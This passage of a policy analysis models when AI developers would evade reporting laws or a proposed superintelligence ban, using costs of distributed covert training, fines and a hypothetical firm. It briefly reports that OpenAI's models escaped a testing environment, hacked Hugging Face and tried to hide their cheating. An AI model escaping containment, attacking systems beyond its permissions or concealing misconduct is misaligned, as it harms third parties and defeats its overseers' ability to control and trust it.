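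Losses of different kinds multiply, so a run that lost as much to drift as the eight copies did, and as much to slow links and breakdowns as the 330 machines did, would have a multiplier of about 2. That is well below the break-even multiplier of 3.5 in the example of a ban. But even the lowest figure in the table is above the break-even multiplier of 1.02 in the earlier example of a reporting law.

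The multiplier could be much higher for a run spread across many more sites. Epoch AI interprets Charles and colleagues' results to mean that training with eight copies takes about 1.5 times as much compute as training with one. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as centralised training. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, since it extends a pattern found with eight copies to 10,000.

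In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman simulated training on dispersed hardware and found that it cost about three times as much as centralised training at 10^25 FLOP. The cost rose from millions of dollars at 10^24 FLOP to billions at 10^26. Rahman considers such costs unattractive today but thinks developers might pay them if rules became a bottleneck. A ban is far more likely than a reporting duty to become a bottleneck.

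How the cost of secret training grows with compute matters as much as the threefold figure. In the simulation, a hundredfold increase in compute raised that cost about a thousandfold or more. If the cost of open training rises in proportion to compute, the stealth multiplier must be at least ten times as high at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^24. Inefficiency would then strongly deter secret runs at the frontier but only weakly deter runs just above a very low cap.

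### What could make the multiplier higher or lower

The largest uncertainty is how these methods behave far beyond the scale at which anyone has tested them. Using more copies raises s and training a larger model lowers it, but a covert frontier run might involve both, and no experiment shows which effect would be larger. Small sites could also prevent the developer from training a model of the ideal size. The threefold estimate does not include that loss, which would raise s above 3.

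Other considerations suggest the simulation is too pessimistic. Rahman says its assumptions beyond the tested range typically err in that direction, and some have already proved too cautious. Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than the simulation originally allowed, with little loss of quality, so Rahman revised the simulation. Further improvements in long-distance training would lower s again. But Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tried many of these techniques at scale or in combination, and that some will probably fail.

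If general progress in AI, such as better algorithms, halves the cost of training both in one data centre and across many sites, s stays the same. But the covert run costs half as much as before, so a developer that couldn't previously afford it may be able to.

Greater use of reinforcement learning would lower s. In this stage, which follows initial training on text, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Different sites can generate attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow links between sites matter much less. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

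Suppose dispersal triples the cost of the initial training but adds only 20% to the cost of reinforcement learning. If each stage accounts for half the cost of training openly, the overall multiplier is 2.1. A developer that started from someone else's published model could skip the first stage, and its multiplier would be only 1.2.

Costs outside the simulation raise s. Rahman's estimate covers only hardware, not the staff needed to run many sites or any money spent on concealment. It also omits losses from delay. If dispersed chips do a third as much useful work, a four-month run takes a year unless the developer buys three times as many chips. By then, competitors may have released something better. A developer can count that loss as a higher s or as a lower value for the covert model, but shouldn't count it as both.

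Talent may be harder to replace than hardware. Training across many sites is harder to engineer than training at one, and few people have done it on a large scale. Lidin and colleagues saw their model's progress level off late in the run and had to adjust how they combined updates. A covert team would have to solve such problems without outside advice, and it would struggle to recruit people who want to publish or who refuse to break the law. Nobody has measured how much this would add to s, but even Prime Intellect, which specialises in distributed training, chose a centralised system for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

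## Under reporting laws, is there anything worth hiding?

The earlier example assumed, for illustration, that complying with a reporting law would cost $2 million, too little to justify even the mildest inefficiency of distributed training. How much a developer actually loses by reporting depends on what the law requires. Preparing a report takes staff time, and the report might reveal something about expensive work to competitors.

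### What the five laws require

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Tell the government about large runs and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Notify the AI Office, assess risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register, publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
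| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish safety plans, report incidents, undergo yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies also had to explain how they protected their models from theft and hand over the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which wilfully withholding information can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

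Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP. The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this total includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only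 publish a high-level transparency report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

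New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the Illinois law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

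For a developer considering a covert run, the most important difference between these laws is whether they require notice of the run. The US order did and the EU Act does, but SB 53 does not. If Tarn, the invented company from earlier, trained its model in California without telling the state, that alone would not break the law. It would still have to publish its safety framework, because the legal definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

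Most of what SB 53 requires is due when a developer releases a model. Hiding the data centre is of little use by then, because anyone can see that Tarn is selling a powerful model and has not published a report on it.

### What the paperwork costs

Very few figures exist for the cost of complying with these laws. When the US Commerce Department drafted reporting rules under the federal order in September 2024, it estimated that complying would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year.

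An outside assessment takes more work. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

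That adds up to about half a year's work for one person. If that person costs $500,000 a year, METR's labour was worth roughly $265,000. This leaves out the time Anthropic's staff spent gathering data, answering questions and checking the results for secrets, which may have cost more. But Anthropic agreed to this assessment voluntarily, and it went much deeper than the reports SB 53 requires.

A large developer might need a permanent team. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is probably a high estimate for the laws now in force. If Tarn trained one large model a year at a computing cost of $210 million, and the expected penalty for hiding it were $300,000, the break-even multiplier would still be only 1.02.

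### What a report might give away

Revealing secrets in a report could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. Suppose Tarn has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If a report helped competitors take customers worth four days' revenue, Tarn would lose about $220 million. Hiding the run at a stealth multiplier of 2 would add $210 million to its training costs. Even concealment this expensive could therefore be worthwhile, before counting any penalty, if the report would reveal valuable secrets.

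AI companies guard such secrets closely. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

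These redactions are evidence that Anthropic valued the information, but they don't show how much. A company loses little by redacting too much, so it may remove anything that has even a slight chance of helping a competitor. The arrangement also protected Anthropic's secrets even though METR saw the unredacted evidence, published its main conclusions and disclosed which of them depended on redacted material.

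The laws offer similar protection for confidential information. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. EU officials must by law protect confidential information they receive. A developer may still worry that its reports will leak or that the government will use them to justify a ban, but none of the five laws requires it to publish its training methods.

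Two developers have recently published sensitive data that no law required them to disclose. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Twelve days later Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's loss curve, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

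Outsiders quickly analysed OpenAI's figures, which covered 13 models. The accompanying chart also showed one that OpenAI used only internally. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. A competitor could learn from this that OpenAI had made a large advance in pretraining, and roughly when, but not how to reproduce it.

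Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the data "at a real cost to itself", but noted that such scores are hard to compare between companies because their data and methods differ. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate with no inside information, who suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic. If Calvin was right, Anthropic published in December something it had redacted a month earlier, which would suggest that exposure matters less once a competitor has disclosed something similar.

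Voluntary disclosures are an imperfect guide to how much compulsory reporting would hurt companies, because the companies chose what to publish and when. They also had years to benefit from keeping the older figures private. A law might require the same figures before a model's release, when they would be most useful to competitors.

A compute figure alone can reveal a lot. Analysts revised their estimates within a day of Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had assumed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on hardware equivalent to 50,000 H100s. He halved that to 25,000 and cut his estimate of the parameters each model uses at a time from 650 billion to 450 billion. These are guesses, but they show why a developer might prefer to give its compute total to a regulator in confidence.

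### Filing, refusing and hiding compared

Tarn could also train the model openly and refuse to file. The table compares this with filing and hiding, in millions of dollars, at two levels of fine. The lower fine, $1 million, is the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The higher fine, $600 million, is 3% of turnover for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The calculation assumes that the law requires notice of the run, that filing costs $5 million, and that the authorities have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden run.

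| Choice | Expected extra cost if the fine is 1 | Expected extra cost if the fine is 600 |
|---|---|---|
| File the report | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse openly and pay the fine | 1 | 600 |
| Hide the run, at a multiplier of 2 | 210.3 | 390 |

When the fine is small, hiding is much the worst choice. It costs (s − 1)K + pF, while refusal costs F, so hiding is cheaper than refusal only if

(s − 1)K < (1 − p)F

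With a fine of $1 million, secrecy makes sense only if it raises Tarn's training cost by less than a third of 1%. Open refusal looks even better than filing in the table because the table counts only one violation. Five missing documents could bring fines of $5 million, and customers and officials would notice a company that openly broke a safety law.

The larger fine makes hiding cheaper than refusing if the multiplier is below 3, but filing is still far cheaper than either. The report would cost Tarn $5 million, while the expected penalty for hiding is $180 million, not counting the cost of secrecy.

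A developer could deceive a regulator without hiding any hardware, by training the model in its usual data centre and reporting a false compute figure. The regulators described earlier have no independent technical way to check that figure. With no hardware to hide, the stealth multiplier would be close to 1, so only the expected penalty would deter the developer. On the figures in the table, a 30% chance of a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $300,000, much less than the $5 million cost of filing honestly. With the $600 million fine, a false report would cost more than an honest one once the chance of discovery passed 0.8%.

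The strong result for reporting laws therefore applies to hidden data centres. It is much less reassuring about false or incomplete reports, which cost almost nothing to produce. To deter such reports, a regulator needs large enough penalties and a way to detect them, such as audits or reports from staff. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, and the Illinois audits should make false figures riskier from 2028.

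### How compliance falls short

The known disputes are about what developers disclose, and none involves a hidden training run. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for disputes over disclosure because, according to the State Assembly's analysis, it sets no standards for the content of a framework. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a vague document may be enough to comply.

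This was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about risks while the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check those disclosures. But over a year after the law passed, the report still treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

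A report can also be accurate yet omit something important. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

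The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

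SB 53 may even discourage large developers from making specific promises in their published frameworks, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

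If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke the law in public, with a model that anyone could examine. Whether it did depends on the meaning of OpenAI's own framework. A more precise framework would have made the dispute easier to settle, but harder for OpenAI to defend itself in.

Incident reports raise a similar problem of definition. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both definitions.

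This became a practical concern in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state government recommended wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state instead of by the companies, and mandatory independent testing while a model is still in training (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These proposals are not yet law.

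OpenAI's request is weak evidence that large developers find the present duties bearable. A company struggling to comply would be unlikely to ask for more, but OpenAI had a reputation to repair after an embarrassing incident, and stricter rules might burden smaller competitors more heavily than OpenAI.

Companies that dislike a reporting duty can also object to it openly. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both decisions were lawful, because the code is only one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that rejects it has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Meta could therefore resist part of the burden, though doing so brought some bad publicity and perhaps closer attention from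 regulators.

### Models that stay below the threshold

Many models now fall outside these duties because their developers train them efficiently. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to a clarification passed on by backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts those stages too, so most of the year's Claude models probably fall below the SB 53 threshold. Nesov points out that the wording allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If any did, the company would still be a frontier developer and need a published framework.

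Reaching the same capability with less computing isn't evasion. Any developer would like to do it, and there is no sign that Anthropic improved its methods to get around the law. Tarn's smaller run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would avoid the report and cut its computing bill from $210 million to about $63 million, whereas a covert run would avoid the report but make training more expensive.

The public still loses the information. Nesov guesses that advances available in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now need only 10^26. At that rate, within about a year, a reporting law with a fixed threshold could stop covering models as capable as those it was written for.

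The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. That would bring many efficient models back under the law and match the EU's figure, but it would also cover more companies.

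Legislators could instead measure how much a developer spends. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A large company could not escape such a law by making each run more efficient unless its costs fell below those amounts. The law would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The Reason Foundation also warns that developers will face a confusing patchwork of rules if every state chooses its own definition.

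Another approach is to measure the model itself. Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards, and one METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks it is much better than compute because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. But Radar Digital notes that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities despite nearly identical pretraining losses. Reinforcement learning had improved them in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture, so a reporting law based only on that loss would have treated all three alike.

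A compute threshold would still leave disputes about what to count. Developers often train one model on text generated by another, which may have taken far more compute to train. The EU Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate such text. California's definition lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but not generated text. The same model could therefore exceed a threshold under the EU Act but not an identical one under California's law.

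Lowering the threshold would also increase the incentive to hide. If filing costs $5 million and the expected penalty is $300,000, the break-even multiplier is 1.07 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $70 million, and 1.67 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million. The 330-machine experiment described earlier implies a multiplier of 1.6, slightly below the break-even point for the smaller run. A small developer that faced the full cost of a large company's safety reports could therefore have a reason to hide its run.

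SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. If a company with a $7 million training run has to spend only $50,000 filing a short notice, hiding the run would save it at most $50,000, which is less than the expected penalty of $300,000.

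## What does a ban put at stake for a company?

A company that breaks the reporting laws risks a fine and some unwelcome attention, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put the whole company at risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026. It is not law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But the bill combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licensing system, so it is useful for working out what a company would lose by obeying a ban and what it would risk by breaking one.

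### What the Act would forbid

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The summary defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

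The Act would also pause work on advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The pause would therefore work as a cap at 10^25 FLOP, and licensing would later replace it.

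People who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The penalties would also apply to anyone who attempted to violate or circumvent the Act, so even a legal workaround could be dangerous for a company.

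The sponsors' main reason for the ban is that AI companies are losing control of their products. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. More than 1,000 AI agents took part, and OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The press release also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise, so the law should hold them to it.

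### Whether it would reach today's models

Del Schlangen objects in Reason magazine in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw AI systems that companies already use. The bill bans superintelligence itself, and it also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Use inside a company counts as deployment. One of the traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors themselves said in their announcement that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI".

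Other traits on the list raise the same difficulty. One is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a company could not safely ignore signs that its model had a forbidden trait.

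The sponsors seem to intend a narrower ban. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the new department's tasks would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model instead of destroying it. But a company's lawyers would have to base their advice on the bill's text, and under Reason's reading, a company might be breaking the law before it had trained anything new.

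### What a company could still do

If Casar's reading is right, Tarn could keep selling its existing models and continue any research that didn't need a banned model. It could also train new models below 10^25 FLOP, which would each cost up to about $7 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices.

Under a ban, a company could still keep most of its chips busy running existing models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes among its options a temporary pause that makes companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A softer option would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with the code and results made public, and leave 5% for everything else. Under either rule, a company would still have a business, and it would lose customer revenue from every chip it moved to a covert run.

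Tarn's lawful income discourages evasion in two ways. Some of it would disappear if Tarn evaded the ban, because the covert run would need the same chips and engineers, so that part belongs in the lawful fallback, V0. The rest would continue during the covert run, but it belongs in the penalty, F, because Tarn would lose it if the authorities discovered the run and dissolved the company.

In the earlier example, the lawful fallback was worth $200 million and the break-even multiplier under a ban was 3.5. If the ban also forced the company to withdraw its existing models and the fallback fell to $50 million, the multiplier would rise to 5. A broad definition of what is banned therefore gives companies less to lose by breaking the law, though legislators may prefer it because it leaves fewer loopholes.

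Foreign competition could also shrink Tarn's fallback. If foreign companies kept improving their models during a US pause, Tarn's customers might gradually leave, and its lawful business would be worth less each year. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that a US pause would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. An international limit would ease the problem more directly, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would preserve access to current, safe applications.

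### What a secret model is worth

In the worked example, a covert model was worth $1 billion, as much as an open one. That overstates the covert model's value, because secrecy rules out most of the usual ways to make money from a model. Tarn couldn't advertise it or show it to investors. Insurers would be unlikely to cover a deliberate crime, and if an employee took a copy to a competitor, Tarn could hardly sue. Even after the pause, Tarn would need the department's approval for a model whose plans it had never submitted.

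Suppose $800 million of the model's value comes from customers and $200 million from its use in Tarn's own research. If Tarn can't sell the model, only the $200 million is left. With a 30% chance of losing the model, that $200 million is worth $140 million on average, which is less than the expected penalty of $150 million. Tarn would therefore lose money on average by evading the ban, even if the training were free.

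A company could still profit from a few uses of a secret model that don't give customers access to it, such as designing a drug or trading in financial markets. But many companies already do such work with lawful models, so the company would gain only the value of the secret model's advantage over those models.

AI research is probably the most valuable secret use. A model that found better training methods could help Tarn improve the small models it sells lawfully. If this were worth $3 billion to the company, the break-even multiplier would be 17.5, far above any estimate of the inefficiency of distributed training at 10^25 FLOP. METR's study of Anthropic makes large gains at least plausible. Reason reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

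That doesn't mean a secret model would double Tarn's rate of progress, because Tarn could already use its lawful models for research. But it suggests a weakness in a ban on superintelligence. Secrecy destroys most of the value of an ordinary commercial model, but much less of the value of a model that can do AI research, and such models are one of the main things the ban is meant to prevent.

Tarn might also train a model secretly and wait for the pause to end, but this looks less profitable. As mentioned earlier, Vladimir Nesov guessed that recent advances had made pretraining about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that cost $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years. If the pause ended then, Tarn could train the same model openly for that price.

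The covert model would then save Tarn $11 million and the time needed for training. If the model would earn $1 billion over two years and training took four months, the head start would be worth about $170 million. At a stealth multiplier of 3, Tarn would have spent $300 million to get it. A head start could be worth more in a market where the first company to release a model keeps most of the customers. But the Act sets no end date for the pause, and Tarn would risk discovery by keeping the model until the pause ended.

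### What dissolution would cost

The threat of dissolution affects large and small companies very differently. Suppose that Tarn's other business is worth $20 billion and that the authorities would certainly dissolve the company if they discovered a covert run. With the other figures from the worked example, evasion at a multiplier of 3 would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 2.4%. Above a 3.3% chance, evasion would lose money even if secrecy added nothing to the cost of training.

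If the authorities catch a start-up with no other business and a lawful fallback worth only $20 million, the most they can do is take the model and dissolve the company. The break-even multiplier in this case is 6.8. Dissolution is a fairly mild threat to a company that exists only to train the forbidden model, because it has much less to lose than a company with millions of customers.

Prison terms fill part of this gap. Having no money does not protect a start-up's founders from prison, and many people would refuse a 30% chance of a long sentence whatever the potential profit. In a large company, an executive who approved a covert run also could not leave a prison term to a successor.

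### Caps compared with a total moratorium

The gain from breaking a cap depends on how much better the forbidden model would be than the best lawful one. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds $300 million to a model's value. The forbidden model still costs $100 million to train openly and is worth $1 billion. Instead of training a model, the developer could pursue another line of business worth $200 million. The chance of discovery and the fine are the same as before.

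| Rule | Best lawful fallback ($ million) | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at a tenth of the forbidden run's compute | 690 | below 0 |
| Cap at a hundredth | 399 | 1.5 |
| Cap at a thousandth | 200 | 3.5 |
| Total moratorium | 200 | 3.5 |

With the highest cap, the lawful model would be so good that the developer would not evade even if covert training were free. With the lowest cap, the lawful model would be worth only about $100 million, so the developer would choose its other business instead. It would then have as much reason to evade as under a total moratorium.

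The result is sensitive to the assumption of a steady $300 million. If the forbidden model could do something that no smaller model could, such as run a research programme without human help, even the highest cap would leave a much larger gap between the lawful model and the forbidden one. If customers cared mainly about price, the gap might be small under all three caps.

A high cap lets developers build more powerful models, which makes it easier to enforce but also less protective. Legislators who think a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is already dangerous can't solve that problem by setting the limit at 10^26. But if two caps would protect the public about equally well, the higher one should produce less evasion.

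A rule that limits how developers use their models can also leave them a good fallback. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A company that broke this rule would get better research tools nine months early. That could be valuable, but the company could use the same tools lawfully if it waited.

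### The two effects of algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers train a given model with less compute. Under a cap, this improves the best model a developer may lawfully train, which makes compliance more attractive. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach any forbidden capability in secret.

If training becomes three times as efficient, the lawful model under the cap at a hundredth of the forbidden run's compute gains about $143 million in value, which raises the fallback from $399 million to $542 million. The cost of training the forbidden model openly falls from $100 million to $33 million. But its break-even multiplier falls from 1.5 to about 0.2, because the improvement in the lawful model outweighs the saving on the covert one.

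A determined evader could use the better algorithms to train a still more powerful model with the original amount of compute. That model would be worth about $1.14 billion, with a break-even multiplier of about 1.1. In this example, algorithmic progress makes evading the cap less attractive even for a developer that takes full advantage of the better algorithms.

If the law forbids a capability instead of an amount of compute, the developer may not use the better algorithms to bring its lawful model up to the forbidden level. If its fallback stays at $200 million, the algorithms only make the forbidden model cheaper, and the break-even multiplier rises from 3.5 to 10.5.

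The Act contains both kinds of rule. Its pause applies above 10^25 FLOP, but its bans on superintelligence and precursor traits apply however little compute a model needs. The bans close an important gap in a compute cap, since an efficient model can be dangerous below the threshold. But the temptation to evade them would probably grow each year as the forbidden capabilities became cheaper to develop. Lowering a compute cap to keep up with progress would have a similar effect, because each reduction would limit further what developers could lawfully sell.

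### Why a small breach should carry a smaller penalty

The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if the law punishes a minor assault as severely as a murder, the attacker has no reason to stop at assault. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A penalty should discourage people from breaking the law, and it should also discourage those who break it anyway from doing something worse.

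Suppose a developer can break a cap by a little or by a lot. The small breach costs $100 million to carry out in secret and produces a model worth $750 million. The large one costs $300 million and produces a model worth $1.1 billion. The chance of discovery is 30% for both. The table shows the developer's average payoff in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Fine of 500 for any breach | Fine of 100 for the small breach, 500 for the large one | Fine of 1,000 for any breach |
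|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the cap | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Small breach | 275 | 395 | 125 |
| Large breach | 320 | 320 | 170 |

If every breach carries a $500 million fine, the developer chooses the large breach. Lowering the fine for the small breach leads it to train the less dangerous model instead, but also makes breaking the law more profitable. A $1 billion fine for any breach makes complying the developer's best choice.

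Severe penalties therefore work well as long as they deter everyone. If some developers will break the law anyway, because they have little to lose or don't expect to be caught, a graduated penalty limits the damage they do. A ban on dangerous models has to deal with both developers who can be deterred and those who can't, and no single schedule of fines is ideal for both.

Under the Act, a judge could impose a prison term shorter than the 20-year maximum, but dissolution cannot be scaled to the offence. A company that expected the authorities to dissolve it for training a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would risk nothing more by going to 10^27, apart from its executives' liberty. If Reason's reading is correct, the same would be true of a company that already possessed a model with a forbidden trait. Because the penalties also cover attempts, a company that regretted starting a covert run might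 see little benefit in abandoning it halfway. Explicitly promising leniency to companies that stopped and reported themselves would give it a reason to do so.

Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would instead fine a company at least $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced AI system without complying, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company in violation would always have a reason to stop sooner. But the minimum fine depends on how long the violation lasts, not on how dangerous the model is, and $1 million a day would be less than 2% of revenue for a company the size of Tarn.

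### Why the heaviest penalties may be rare

A company would also consider whether the authorities would carry out a threat to dissolve it. Dissolving a large AI company would hurt employees and shareholders who knew nothing about the covert run, as well as customers who depend on its models, possibly including government departments. Judges and juries might demand stronger proof before agreeing to such a drastic penalty, and the company could afford to fight the case for years.

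Unclear definitions would make the authorities even more reluctant. If many existing models have a precursor trait, prosecutors can't dissolve every company that owns such a model. They would have to prosecute a few violations and ignore the rest, so each company could reasonably hope to escape prosecution.

Suppose Tarn's other business is worth $20 billion, and that if the authorities discovered a covert run there, they would dissolve the company in one case out of 20 and fine it $100 million in the rest. Discovery would then cost Tarn an average of 0.05 × $20,000 million + 0.95 × $100 million = $1,095 million. If the authorities always imposed a fine of $1.1 billion instead, it would deter Tarn just as well and do much less harm to everyone else.

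Dissolution can still be useful. A government might keep it for the most serious violations, as the Norwegian regulators that Nyborg and Telle studied did with their harshest punishment. It could dissolve a company that deliberately trained a superintelligent model, and use large fines or prison for lesser offences. Prison is probably a more credible threat than dissolution, since a court can imprison the executives responsible without closing the company. The department could also refuse a charter to a company that had evaded the pause, and a large developer would then lose a great deal of future business.

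### When a company should still comply

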